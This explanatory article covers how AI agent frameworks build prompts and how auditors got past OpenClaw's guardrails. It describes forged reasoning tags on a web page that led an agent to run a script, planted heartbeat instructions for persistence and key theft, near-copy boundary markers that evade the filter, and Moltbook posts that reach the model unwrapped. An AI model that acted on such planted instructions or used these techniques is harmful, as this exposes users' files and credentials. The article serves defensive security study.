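# Security audits of AI agent guardrails against control sequences and indirect prompt injection

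## Agents, untrusted text and control sequences

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a web browser, a file reader or a command line, until it has a result. An agent framework is the software that runs this loop and connects the model to its tools, files, memory and message channels. Much of what an agent reads, such as web pages, emails, chat messages and code, comes from people other than its user. Any of these people can put instructions in what they write, and the model may carry out those instructions while it has access to the user's files and accounts.

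Developers try to prevent this with guardrails, which are checks or labels they add around the model to stop harmful inputs or actions. Security auditors have repeatedly gotten past these guardrails. Some of the failures come from careless code, and others from the way a language model takes in text.

### How an agent builds its prompt

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) divides an agent into a model, a memory that stores knowledge and past actions, a set of tools, and the environment that the tools reach. Some tools only fetch information, such as search and file reading. Others change things by sending emails, writing files or running commands. If an agent has both kinds, text written by a stranger can enter through the first and trigger actions through the second.

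The model takes a single sequence of text, the prompt, and continues it, so the framework has to write everything relevant into that sequence. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt starts as a list of items, each with a role that indicates how much weight its content should carry. The roles, from most to least weight, are system, developer, user and assistant. Before the user's request, Codex adds a message about file permissions, any instructions the developer has configured, the user's standing instructions, and a short note on the current folder and shell. OpenAI's server puts a system message and the tool definitions near the front and turns the list into one prompt.

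The model then either answers or requests a tool call. If it requests one, Codex runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. In Bolin's example the tool prints a repository's README file, so whatever the README's writer put there is now in the prompt, after the user's request. One turn can contain hundreds of such calls. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, which saves computation, so a paragraph a stranger wrote that entered the prompt in the third call is still there at the two-hundredth, unless Codex has condensed the conversation.

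OpenAI's (2025) guide to its open-weight gpt-oss models shows a complete prompt of this kind, from a sample conversation about the weather in San Francisco. The prompt is one continuous text containing, in order, the system message, the developer's instructions, the user's question, the model's reasoning, the tool call, the weather service's reply and the opening of the next answer. Only a few reserved markers and role names separate the weather service's data from the developer's instructions.

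Language models lack the barrier that conventional software keeps between code and data. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) compares this to early telephone networks, which carried routing signals and voices on the same line. Callers learned to imitate the signalling tones to make free long-distance calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues would like a similar separation for language models but see no straightforward way to build it with current architectures.

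A developer also cannot simply tell the model to disregard every instruction outside the user's own message. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that tool documentation comes from outside too, and it has to change what the agent does or the agent could not learn to use the tool. They also describe an agent that is summarising one issue in a bug tracker, finds that it depends on another, and sensibly reads both. Whether a sentence counts as an instruction depends on its context. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) has an example in which the same email, word for word, is plain data in one context and an implied order to share project details in another.

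### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads while doing a task for someone else. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a long document, and a stranger has added a line telling any AI reader to skip the summary and reply only with the word "canary". If the agent replies "canary", the injection has worked. Hines and colleagues used a harmless test of this kind in their experiments because the outcome is easy to check.

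*Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described indirect prompt injection early on and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user tries to get around the model's rules, the user here is a bystander and often the victim. The wording of an injection may also be innocent. A request to transfer fifty dollars is ordinary when the account holder types it but an attack when it appears in someone else's web page, so a check of the wording alone cannot tell the two apart.

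The same mechanism can do real damage when the model has access to tools. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested Google's Gemini 2.0 with no defences in place. In each scenario, the user asks for a summary of an email or calendar invitation containing planted text meant to make the model send out private data from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. In every scenario, at least one of three automated attack methods produced a text that worked on more than 70% of the test conversations. Creating a highly successful text cost less than $10. They also found that models that follow instructions better are in some cases easier to attack, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

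### Three kinds of control sequence

An injection can consist entirely of plain sentences, but attackers often add control sequences, which are strings that a model, a framework or a terminal treats as structure or commands instead of ordinary text. Control sequences fall into three kinds, according to the software that interprets them.

Control tokens are reserved entries in a model's vocabulary that mark roles and the boundaries between turns. The model's developer adds them and trains the model on many conversations formatted with them.

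Framework tags belong to the agent framework. Codex, for example, puts its notes on permissions and the working folder between XML-like tags. Boundary markers are also framework tags. A framework places them around untrusted content to show the model where that content starts and ends. OpenClaw's external-content wrapper, which HiddenLayer reviewed in February 2026, works this way.

The remaining kind consists of character codes that act on terminals or that people cannot see. A terminal, the text window in which a command-line agent runs, treats some codes as commands to move the cursor, change colours or erase part of the screen, so text that a model merely repeats can alter what its user sees. Christodorescu and colleagues include a terminal attack among their eleven case studies of real attacks on agents. Other characters are invisible, so a model can receive input that a person checking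 the page cannot see. A filter that checks only for chat markers will miss both terminal codes and invisible characters.

### One role header, two encodings

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into pieces and replaces each piece with a number from the vocabulary. The AI company Mistral used to mark the user's turn with a bracketed string that its tokenizer handled like any other text. As Mistral's *Control Tokens* explains, users could type the same string into their messages and break the layout of the conversation. Mistral's later tokenizers therefore use new token numbers that do not correspond to any string. The software inserts these numbers directly, and a user who types the old string gets ordinary tokens.

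*Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026), a guide from the security company HiddenLayer, lists the token numbers for the header that opens a system message in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The header consists of a start marker, the word "system" and a separator. With special tokens enabled, the tokenizer turns it into the three tokens 200264, 17360 and 200266. Without them, the tokenizer splits both markers into smaller pieces, and the header becomes 13 ordinary tokens. The word "system" is token 17360 in both cases because only the markers are reserved, and anybody can type the role word.

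A framework keeps untrusted text separate from control tokens only if it encodes that text with special tokens switched off and adds the real markers afterwards. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relays a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that many programs do not do this. Karpathy compares the result to SQL injection, a web attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. In Willison's own example, which uses Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, the widely used Hugging Face library by default turned the written-out assistant marker into the single reserved token 32001. It split the marker into six harmless tokens only with an optional setting.

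OpenAI's tokenizer is stricter and by default raises an error when text matches a special token, because such tokens can trick a model into unwanted behaviour, according to a copy of the code on GeneNetwork's site. Refusing such text can also block legitimate material. In *Disallowed special token found*, a thread on the forum of the coding-tool company Sourcegraph, a user named krzysztop described a repository of teaching material about language models that the assistant would not read because the files contained the markers that the material explained. A reply said the block was deliberate. Another post suggested escaping the markers by replacing them with a safe spelling.

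Correctly encoding untrusted text does not fully prevent these attacks either. Yeung reports that many models recognise their own markers even when they are encoded as ordinary tokens, and give the text after them more authority than an instruction without markers. Markers from other companies' models can also work, as can invented ones. Yeung gives examples from HiddenLayer's attacks on products but no success rates, so the size of the effect is unclear. It is plausible, though, that a string can resemble a system header closely enough for the model to treat it as one, whatever its token IDs.

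Framework tags have no safe encoding to fall back on. A reserved token requires a tokenizer entry and matching training, and developers who build a framework on another company's model usually control neither. They can only write strings, and the tokenizer treats a framework's tag the same as an identical tag from a stranger. Yeung recounts that in HiddenLayer's test of the code editor Cursor, a leaked system prompt revealed the tag names. The testers then put text between identical tags in a repository, and the model gave it the same authority as the framework's own messages.

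A framework can make its markers harder to guess by drawing a new one at random for each request, as Hines and colleagues suggest. If the marker has k characters drawn from a set of N, an attacker has a one in Nᵏ chance of guessing it, or one in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20. This protects against forged markers, but a model may still follow instructions inside the marked text even if it recognizes the marker.

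### The instruction hierarchy

Model developers have tried to solve the problem by training models to rank instructions according to their source, a ranking called the instruction hierarchy. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) introduced it and found that training on examples of conflicting instructions worked far better than explaining the ranking in a system message.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's current order of priority as system, developer, user, tool, and states the rule exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the i-th role would accept, counting down from the highest. Then Bᵢ is the intersection of Bᵢ₋₁ and Cᵢ if that intersection is non-empty, and Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the user's request has no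 effect.

Read literally, the hierarchy rule removes only instructions that conflict with higher-priority ones. It would leave in place a planted request that no higher-priority message forbids, such as one to send a copy of a report to an additional address. A developer who relies on the hierarchy still has to tell the model, or train it, to treat tool output as data rather than instructions.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacker model that wrote lower-priority messages conflicting with higher-priority rules, tested them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them. A short Python program scored each response. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model still broke the higher-priority rule in nearly 12% of cases with human testers, which is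 a high rate when an attacker can retry freely.

Other 2026 work points to limits in the design itself. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can give a lower-priority request too much weight internally, even though developers train it not to. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) objects that privilege depends on a few role labels fixed in training. A company's own database and an anonymous web page both count as tool output, so they have the same rank. A separate experiment on how models recognise who is speaking suggests that they can disregard the labels altogether.

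### Kinds of guardrail

Developers add several kinds of guardrails around the model. For an audit, the most important distinction is between the parts of each guardrail that run as ordinary code, with the same result every time, and the parts that depend on a model or a person.

| Guardrail | What it does | What code enforces | What depends on a model or person |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt rule | Tells the model not to follow instructions in outside content | Nothing | The model's compliance |
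| Spotlighting | Marks or transforms untrusted text and explains the mark to the model | The marking | Whether the model heeds the mark |
| Pattern filter | Removes, replaces or rejects text that matches a list | The matching and removal | Nothing, but strings not on the list pass |
| Injection classifier | Uses a trained model to flag text that contains an injection | The block after a positive verdict | The verdict |
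| Approval prompt | Pauses before a sensitive action and asks the user | The pause | The user's judgement |
| Sandbox | Limits the files, network and commands a tool can reach | The limit | Nothing, within the tools it covers |

Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate why the distinction matters with a processor bit that stops the machine from executing data as code. Other protections can build on it because it works every time. A check that relies on a language model might be right 99% of the time, and an attacker will look for the cases where it fails.

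Guardrails enforced by code don't necessarily cover every tool, however. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and third-party tools have to provide their own protection. An approval prompt reliably stops the agent, but a person then has to understand what they are being asked to approve. Christodorescu and colleagues list human weakness among the causes in two of their eleven cases.

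Some guardrails that depend on a model do quite well. Shi and colleagues asked a separate model to judge whether the agent's response made sense given the user's request alone. This model received none of the untrusted text, so instructions planted there could not reach it directly. No attack succeeded more than 3% of the time, even after the attackers had adapted to the defense. A warning against disclosing private information also worked fairly well when placed at the end of the prompt, after the retrieved content, with at most about 11% of attacks succeeding. But it would also hinder users who want the agent to pass such information to someone they trust.

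### Spotlighting in 2024 and after

Spotlighting deserves a closer look because so many frameworks use some form of it. The idea in the 2024 Microsoft paper by Hines and colleagues is to change the untrusted text itself so that its origin is plain to the model, and to explain the change in the system prompt. They tried three versions:

- Delimiting puts a marker before the text and another after it.
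- Datamarking runs a marker through the whole text, for instance in place of every space.
- Encoding converts the text to a scheme such as base64, which a capable model can read but which looks nothing like an instruction.

The tests used 1,000 synthetic documents with "canary" injections and ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and an older GPT-3 model. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, a plain rule in the system prompt made almost no difference, while delimiting cut the attack success rate by about half, from around 60%. In summaries, datamarking reduced the rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to 0.0%. The headline result was a drop in the attack success rate from above 50% to below 2%. Datamarking did not harm performance on ordinary tasks, but encoding did on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which made decoding errors. GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

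The attacks were simple, and none was written with the defence in mind. Hines and colleagues advised against using delimiting in practice because an attacker who learns the delimiters can write them into the document and appear to close the untrusted block. Some encodings are no safer. ROT13 shifts each letter by 13 places, so applying it twice restores the original text. An attacker can therefore submit an instruction already encoded in ROT13, which the defence will convert into readable text.

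Later tests let attackers adapt to the defence. Shi and colleagues tested a form of datamarking on Gemini 2.0 that scatters control tokens through the retrieved text. Attacks developed against the undefended model succeeded 13% to 75% of the time, depending on the method. When the same methods were used to develop attacks directly against the defence, they succeeded 65% to 82% of the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested a version with delimiters on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human participants in a competition found another 265 successful attacks.

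These figures are for marked text, so they leave encoding, the strongest of the 2024 versions, largely untested. They also come from harder tasks, in which the attacker wanted a specific tool call rather than a single word. Even so, they show that the 2024 result is not evidence of protection in practice, because a defense with a near-zero attack success rate against fixed attacks can still offer almost no protection against someone who knows the marker is there and writes accordingly.

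## HiddenLayer's review of OpenClaw, February 2026

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent framework that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025 as Warelay, and by early January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. After trademark complaints from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on January 27 and OpenClaw three days later. The project had more than 100,000 GitHub stars by early February and 247,000 by March 2. In mid-February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project.

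HiddenLayer published its review on February 3, when OpenClaw was ten weeks old. HiddenLayer's testers took lasting control of an agent by having it summarise a web page. OpenClaw had a guardrail against this kind of attack, but the guardrail had gaps, and OpenClaw had few other defences.

### Tools, workspace and heartbeat

OpenClaw connects a model of the user's choice to a set of tools. The core tools read, write and edit files, and a tool named exec runs commands on the computer. Other tools fetch web pages or operate a browser. Users can also install skills, which are folders of instructions for particular tasks. Many skills come from ClawHub, a public repository where, at the time of the review, anyone with a GitHub account could publish. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, pointed out that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life.

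The agent works in a folder called the workspace, which holds text files containing the agent's operating instructions, personality, tool notes, user profile and long-term memory. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, a documentation page from May 2026, the framework builds a new system prompt for every run and copies these files into it. By default, it copies up to 12,000 characters per file and 60,000 in total. Anything in the files therefore reaches the model from a highly trusted position.

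OpenClaw can also start work without a request, through a scheduled run called the heartbeat. According to OpenClaw's April 2026 documentation, the framework ran the model every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. It instructed the model to read and strictly follow HEARTBEAT.md, a checklist in the workspace that might include tasks such as checking the inbox for urgent mail. If nothing needed attention, the model replied with a fixed code, which the framework discarded, and the chat history hid the exchange. The checklist was an ordinary file that users could ask the agent to update. OpenClaw has since moved these checks into scheduled jobs and, according to its *Heartbeat migration*, no longer reads the file.

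### The hostile web page

*Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked the agent to summarise a web page that the testers had prepared. The page contained text that imitated the model's own reasoning. The model used exec to download a script from the testers' server and run it. OpenClaw did not ask the user for approval, and no sandbox limited what the script could do. At this point, the testers could have carried out any malicious action.

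HiddenLayer's testers used the script to show how an attacker could stay in control. It added a few lines to the heartbeat checklist, telling the model to visit the testers' server, look for new tasks and carry them out. The model did so every 30 minutes. To make the demonstration quicker, the testers also added a trigger that fired whenever the user greeted the agent. Because OpenClaw copied the checklist into the system prompt of each new session, starting a fresh chat did not remove the instructions. The user's own assistant did the job of the malware that criminals usually need to make infected computers call a server for orders.

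Through this channel, the testers had the agent run another script, which sent them the file where OpenClaw stored the user's keys for model providers and messaging apps in plain text. In a separate test, planted text changed the agent's memory file so that the agent wrote only in capital letters in every later session.

Zenity Labs, another security firm, reached a similar result by a different route. Its *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes planted text that made an agent add a chat connection controlled by the attacker, without the user clicking anything. The attacker could then change the agent's personality file and use scheduled tasks to keep the change in place. This suggests that HiddenLayer's result did not depend on the heartbeat file or on a single page that happened to work.

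Within a week, MITRE (2026), an American non-profit, added HiddenLayer's attack to ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It rated both the prompt injection and the poisoning of the agent's memory as "demonstrated", a step below "realized", its term for techniques already seen in real attacks. The entry summarises HiddenLayer's work without repeating the test, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

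### Tags that anyone could write

OpenClaw's system prompt required the model to put its reasoning and its final answer inside separate pairs of tags, and listed the available skills inside a third. The framework did not remove or block any of these tags in outside content, so the model could receive a web page containing the same tags as the system prompt.

The tags are framework tags, although MITRE's summary calls them control tokens, and the difference affects who can fix the problem. McCauley and colleagues report that most model providers now filter control tokens out of incoming text. Providers cannot do the same for every tag a framework invents, so only OpenClaw's developers could filter OpenClaw's tags.

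The reasoning tag was especially useful to an attacker. Many current models write out intermediate thoughts before they act, and each new step builds on the thoughts already in the prompt. If a web page contains a passage that looks like the model's own reasoning and ends in a decision to run a command, the model may act on that decision. Because the decision appears to be the model's own, the attacker doesn't have to get the model to follow instructions from an outside source.

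McCauley and colleagues say that this made their attack more reliable and let them use a much simpler text, and that even unskilled attackers could do the same. They do not report results for the same text without the tags. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* reports a 60% success rate for forged reasoning against leading models, with near-zero rates for the baselines. But that figure comes from other prompts and tasks, so it does not show how much the tags added in OpenClaw.

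In HiddenLayer's earlier test of Cursor, the testers needed a leaked system prompt to learn the tag names. OpenClaw's source code is public, and the skills tag appears in full in its documentation. Keeping the names secret would have been a weak defence anyway, since Yeung found that models also respond to invented markers.

### Spotlighting with two gaps

OpenClaw tried to separate outside content from instructions with fixed boundary markers, the delimiting form of spotlighting. McCauley and colleagues found that it marked only content from Gmail, web hooks (messages that other online services send automatically) and tools such as the one that fetches web pages. They describe these as a small portion of the routes open to an attacker, which also include messages, files and skills.

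The developers had also anticipated forged markers, the weakness that Hines and colleagues had warned about in 2024. Before passing outside text on, OpenClaw searched it for copies of its own markers and replaced them. But the search caught only exact copies, so a marker that differed by a single character or an extra word went through unchanged. In the testers' example, a simple injection got past the spotlighting, and the model ignored the user's request, ran Python code and produced nonsense.

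The filter compares strings character by character, so a marker with a single difference passes. The model can still recognize the near copy, much as a person reads a misspelled word, because it has learned from a vast number of documents in which people open and close sections in slightly different ways. A longer list of forbidden spellings would not fix this. OpenClaw's opening marker had 32 characters, and inserting one of the 95 printable keyboard characters somewhere in it gives about 3,100 different strings, not counting deletions, substitutions and added words.

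The page in the main demonstration may well have been inside genuine markers when the model read it. The markers covered the tool that fetches web pages, but McCauley and colleagues do not say which tool the agent used. If so, the attack succeeded despite the markers, and extending them to every source would not have stopped it. OpenClaw has since widened the filter to also remove the control tokens of several common model families, according to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*.

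### Decisions left to the model

McCauley and colleagues consider OpenClaw's most serious fault to be that it relies on the model to make security decisions. The system prompt told the agent to stay within its workspace unless the user explicitly asked otherwise, but no code stopped the model from opening other files. The model also decided when to run commands. Once a stranger's text is in the prompt, it can influence all of these decisions.

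OpenClaw's developers do not dispute the general point. Their documentation calls the safety rules in the system prompt "advisory" and refers users to approvals, sandboxing and tool restrictions for enforcement. The disagreement is about the defaults. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, from September 2026, describes the product as a personal assistant for one trusted operator that by default runs commands on the user's machine with no sandboxing and no prompts. These defaults are reasonable if the main danger is a stranger sending the agent orders. They do not help when the trusted operator asks for a summary of an untrustworthy page, and the developers themselves warn in their page on prompt injection that any content the agent reads can carry hostile instructions.

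The review's statement that OpenClaw "never requests user approval" for tools also needs qualification. OpenClaw has an approval mechanism, though its *Exec approvals* explains that running without approval is the default. Some form of the mechanism apparently existed at the time of the review, since MITRE's account of a different attack, dated February 1, mentions that an intruder could turn off user confirmation. HiddenLayer's finding therefore applies to OpenClaw as most people would have installed it, but a careful user could have set it up more safely.

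Many of OpenClaw's tools were the exec tool called with different arguments. Because these tools all went through the same general-purpose command line, a user could not reliably allow one and forbid another, and the behaviour of each tool was hard to audit.

### No central checkpoint

OpenClaw called the model from several parts of its code without routing the calls through a common point. McCauley and colleagues note that this made third-party guardrails hard to add. An agent framework may call its model to answer a chat message, carry out a scheduled check or condense a long conversation. If each of these has its own code, a developer has to install an injection classifier in every one, and an attacker can exploit any that the developer misses. New features can also add model calls that nobody connects to the classifier.

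The same design may explain the patchy spotlighting, since a framework that adds its markers source by source will tend to miss some sources. McCauley and colleagues do not make this connection.

### System-prompt files that the agent can rewrite

HiddenLayer's attack persisted through the workspace files. McCauley and colleagues compare the problem to "write xor execute", a rule from conventional security that lets a program write to a region of memory or execute its contents, but never both. The rule prevents an attacker who writes data into memory from running it as code.

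An agent's system prompt acts like code because it determines what the model does. OpenClaw's workspace files were a security problem because the agent could change them in one session and then follow them as instructions in the next. Skills and tools had the same problem because OpenClaw loaded them from folders the agent could write to.

McCauley and colleagues propose separating these files from the rest of the workspace with a barrier that the agent cannot bypass, and asking the user to approve any change to the system prompt, skills or tools. Blocking only the model's file-editing tool would not have prevented the change in the demonstration, because the script edited the checklist from the command line.

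Strict separation would also remove a feature users like. OpenClaw's agents are supposed to remember things and adjust their own instructions, and the April documentation suggested asking the agent to rewrite its checklist. Having users approve changes would preserve most of this, provided they read what they approve. But approval could not cover every change, because few people would check all the requests from an agent that writes to its memory many times a day.

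### Settings that looked safer than they were

OpenClaw displayed a security warning during installation but left risky defaults in place, even for users who chose manual setup. The settings page could also mislead users who checked it afterwards, because it displayed any setting they had never changed as "false", regardless of its actual default. For example, it showed the tool that fetches web pages as disabled when it was enabled.

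This bug is trivial compared with the prompt injection, but it could undermine a user's attempt to secure the system, because someone who believes that the agent cannot fetch web pages has no reason to sandbox it against them. It is also a reason for auditors to test what a tool does instead of relying on the settings page. By September 2026, OpenClaw offered a command that prints the restrictions in force.

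The review also covered problems unrelated to language models. The testers found more than 17,000 OpenClaw installations that anyone could reach over the internet, although the software accepts only local connections by default. They inferred the versions from the names of the files the servers delivered. About a third of the servers ran versions that predated the fix for a serious flaw, which let attackers take over a machine when its user visited a malicious page. The project had fixed the flaw quickly, but these servers had not been updated.

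### What HiddenLayer recommends

Most of the recommendations concern the code around the model. McCauley and colleagues advise developers to require approval before an agent uses a tool, replace the general command line with single-purpose tools, and protect the system prompt files. They also want frameworks to filter control sequences from outside content, apply spotlighting, and send all model traffic through one point.

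They would place an injection classifier at that point, because an attacker can easily get around fixed patterns. They are less keen on using a general language model as a judge, since the attacker can address instructions to the judge as well. This objection applies mainly to judges that read the untrusted text, and the judge that Shi and colleagues tested did not read it.

HiddenLayer has a commercial interest in some of this advice. *Detect and Stop AI Threats at Runtime* advertises HiddenLayer's protection against prompt injection, and the company has also announced tools for detecting and stopping it in running agents. These products closely match the advice to buy or build a classifier and run it at a single point. The review includes no test of a classifier on OpenClaw, so it offers no evidence that one would have caught the attack. The recommendations on approval, sandboxing and protected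 files raise this concern less, and they address the steps that did the damage. If OpenClaw had asked before running the script, the user would have had a chance to refuse. A sandbox without access to the workspace files or the keys would have prevented both the persistence and the theft, even with the model completely fooled.

### How far the evidence goes

The review mixes demonstrations with measurements, design criticism and predictions, and they do not all have the same support.

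| Claim | Support in the review |
|---|---|
| A web page can make the agent run code without approval | Demonstrated |
| Instructions can persist in a workspace file and make the agent contact a server | Demonstrated |
| Near copies of the boundary markers pass the filter | Demonstrated, and checkable in the public code |
| Forged tags make injections more reliable | Stated from experience, with no comparison |
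| The lack of a central checkpoint makes guardrails hard to add | Argued from the design |
| One post on Moltbook could give an attacker control of millions of agents | Predicted, not tested |

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered accounts at the time. The prediction depends on many of those accounts belonging to working agents that would read the post and follow it. McCauley and colleagues note that Moltbook could not verify whether an account belonged to an agent or a person.

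HiddenLayer also does not say how often its attacks worked. One example is enough to establish the gap in the marker filter, because ordinary software usually produces the same result from the same input. A language model can respond differently to the same page from one attempt to the next, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not whether it works nine times in ten or once in a hundred. The review also does not name the model or the version of OpenClaw, which makes it difficult for anyone else to measure the rate.

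The success rate of injection attacks can vary widely. Anthropic reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one benchmark, rising to 5% to 6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model. Even at 0.1%, an attacker whose page received 10,000 visits from agents would succeed about ten times. A user deciding whether to let an agent read email would want to know which figure is closer to their own situation.

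Without an attack's success rate, it is also hard to tell whether a repair has worked. If an attack succeeds 10% of the time, it will probably fail when a developer retries it once after changing the framework, even if the change did nothing. At that rate, the chance of seeing only failures does not fall below 5% until the 29th try.

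## Mint Security's reading of the OpenClaw source code

Mint Security, a start-up founded by Or Sagy and Tomer Shanny, read OpenClaw's source code to find out which outside text reaches the model without a warning, whereas HiddenLayer's testers attacked a running agent. Mint Security's *When AI Agents Browse Unprotected* gives figures for OpenClaw as of February 14, 2026, so it came out at least eleven days after HiddenLayer's review. The auditors worked mainly from version 2026.2.9 and checked some findings against 2026.2.12.

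Like HiddenLayer, Mint Security has a product to sell. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mint Security raises $35M to stop AI agents going off script*, reports that the company came out of stealth in December 2026 with a product that finds, monitors and blocks risky agent actions. However, all its recommendations to OpenClaw's developers are changes to their own code, which they can make without buying anything.

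### Tracing untrusted text

The method is a simple form of taint analysis. An auditor identifies where untrusted text enters a program and where it could do harm, then checks whether every route between them passes through a protective step. In OpenClaw, the text enters through sources such as web pages and emails, and it could do harm once it reaches the model's prompt. The protective step is the external-content wrapper, which puts boundary markers and a warning around the text.

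The auditors searched the whole codebase for the names of the three functions that apply the wrapper. Each match led them to an input that OpenClaw labels. They then searched for the same names in the files that run shell commands and found no matches.

| Input | Wrapped in version 2026.2.9? |
|---|---|
| Pages from the web fetch tool | Yes |
| Web search through Perplexity | Yes |
| Web search through Brave | Yes |
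| Web search through Grok | No, but wrapped in 2026.2.12 |
| Channel metadata (information about a chat channel) | Yes |
| Messages from Gmail and web hooks | Yes |
| Output of shell commands | No |
| Skill files | No |

The Grok row shows that a framework can miss a source when it adds its markers source by source. All three search providers belong to one tool, but the code for each had to call the wrapper separately, and the Grok code didn't.

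A search like this finds the places where the code calls the wrapper, but the auditor still has to think of the places where it should and doesn't. For instance, Mint Security's table has no row for the browser tool, although that tool also brings web pages to the model. A separate OpenClaw change, *fix(security): harden untrusted web tool transcripts*, extended the wrapper to the browser's page snapshots, tab lists and console output, which had apparently been reaching the model without a label too.

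Leaving skill files unwrapped was less clearly a mistake. A skill exists to tell the agent what to do, so a warning to ignore its instructions would make it useless. The user has to decide whether to trust a skill before installing it. Shell output is harder to classify because it can range from a list of the user's own files to a message from a stranger.

### How Moltbook posts reached the model

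The auditors used Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, to show what the gap in shell output meant in practice. Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026. On February 5 it had 1.65 million agents, 202,000 posts and 3.6 million comments, according to Palo Alto Networks' *The Moltbook Case and How We Need to Think about Agent Security* (2026).

To join Moltbook, a user gave their agent a link to the site's skill file. As the file instructed, the agent saved copies of the skill and of a Moltbook checklist, registered an account, and added a Moltbook task to its heartbeat, the scheduled run that needs no request from the user. The agent then regularly downloaded the current checklist from Moltbook and worked through it, reading the feed, commenting and voting. Mint Security gives the interval as 30 minutes, Tenable's *Undercover on Moltbook* as four hours, and Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook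 and OpenClaw* as 30 minutes to four hours.

The skill file told the agent to do all this with a common command-line download program, which the agent ran through exec. The posts therefore came back as shell output, and OpenClaw passed them to the model without markers or a warning. If the file had named OpenClaw's web fetch tool instead, the same posts would have arrived inside the wrapper.

So a skill's author, who might never have heard of the wrapper, decided whether it applied. Mint Security writes that Moltbook's skill exploits the blind spot "by design", but nothing in the audit suggests that Moltbook meant to avoid the wrapper. Most computers have the download program, which is probably reason enough to use it.

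Mint Security says about 2.6% of Moltbook posts contain hidden injections but gives no source for the figure. If the figure is right, an agent that checks Moltbook every half hour and reads 15 new posts each time, as in the auditors' example, would read about 19 posts with hidden injections a day.

An attacker may not have needed to create an account to post from, either. Mint Security cites a January 31 report by the news site 404 Media that a badly configured database let anyone take over any agent's account on Moltbook. Because agents kept downloading the checklist, whoever controlled that file on Moltbook's server could also change what the agents did at their next check.

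Mint Security also describes a gap in how OpenClaw treats the message that starts a session. OpenClaw wraps this message only if the session's name begins with a prefix showing that an email or web hook triggered it. Heartbeat session names lack these prefixes, so OpenClaw treats their opening message as trusted. This seems less serious than the gap in shell output, because the opening message comes from the user's own schedule and a warning to ignore it could stop the heartbeat from working. The gap becomes dangerous once an attacker has changed the scheduled instructions, as HiddenLayer's testers did.

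### Prompt rules, wrapper and marker hardening

Mint Security divides OpenClaw's defences into four layers and assesses each against a hostile Moltbook post. The first is a short safety section in the system prompt. It tells the model that it has no goals of its own and should put human oversight ahead of finishing a task. It also forbids the model to copy itself, manipulate people into loosening its restrictions, or change its own rules unless someone explicitly asks. The auditors call this layer "necessary but not sufficient" because no code enforces it.

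The rules also seem to be written for a model that might seek power for itself, and none of them mentions instructions hidden in outside text. The closest is the advice to pause and ask when instructions conflict, but an attacker can word a request so that it doesn't obviously conflict with anything.

The second layer, the wrapper, does address the right danger. It adds a warning that the wrapped text comes from an untrusted source, that no part of it is a system instruction, and that the model should not run commands mentioned in it unless the user's request calls for them. Mint Security considers the wrapper well engineered for the inputs it covers but entirely ineffective against Moltbook posts, which never pass through it.

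A setting lets operators turn off the wrapper for emails and web hooks. The wrapper is on by default, and a comment in the code marks turning it off as dangerous. The setting has no effect on Moltbook posts, but an operator who finds it at the safe value could easily conclude that all outside text arrives with a warning.

The third layer hardens the wrapper against forged markers. It includes the marker search that HiddenLayer bypassed with near copies, a gap Mint Security also found. Before searching, OpenClaw converts full-width characters (the wide letters and brackets used in East Asian typesetting) into ordinary ones, so the search catches markers written in them. It does not convert other families of look-alike characters. Mint Security concludes that these measures strengthen the wrapper where it runs but offer "zero protection" on the Moltbook path, because they are part of the wrapper,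 which does not run there.

### A detector that only writes to a log

The third layer also includes a detector that searches outside text for phrases common in injections, such as requests to disregard earlier instructions. When it finds one, it logs the match, but OpenClaw still passes the text to the model. A comment in the code confirms that the developers intended this.

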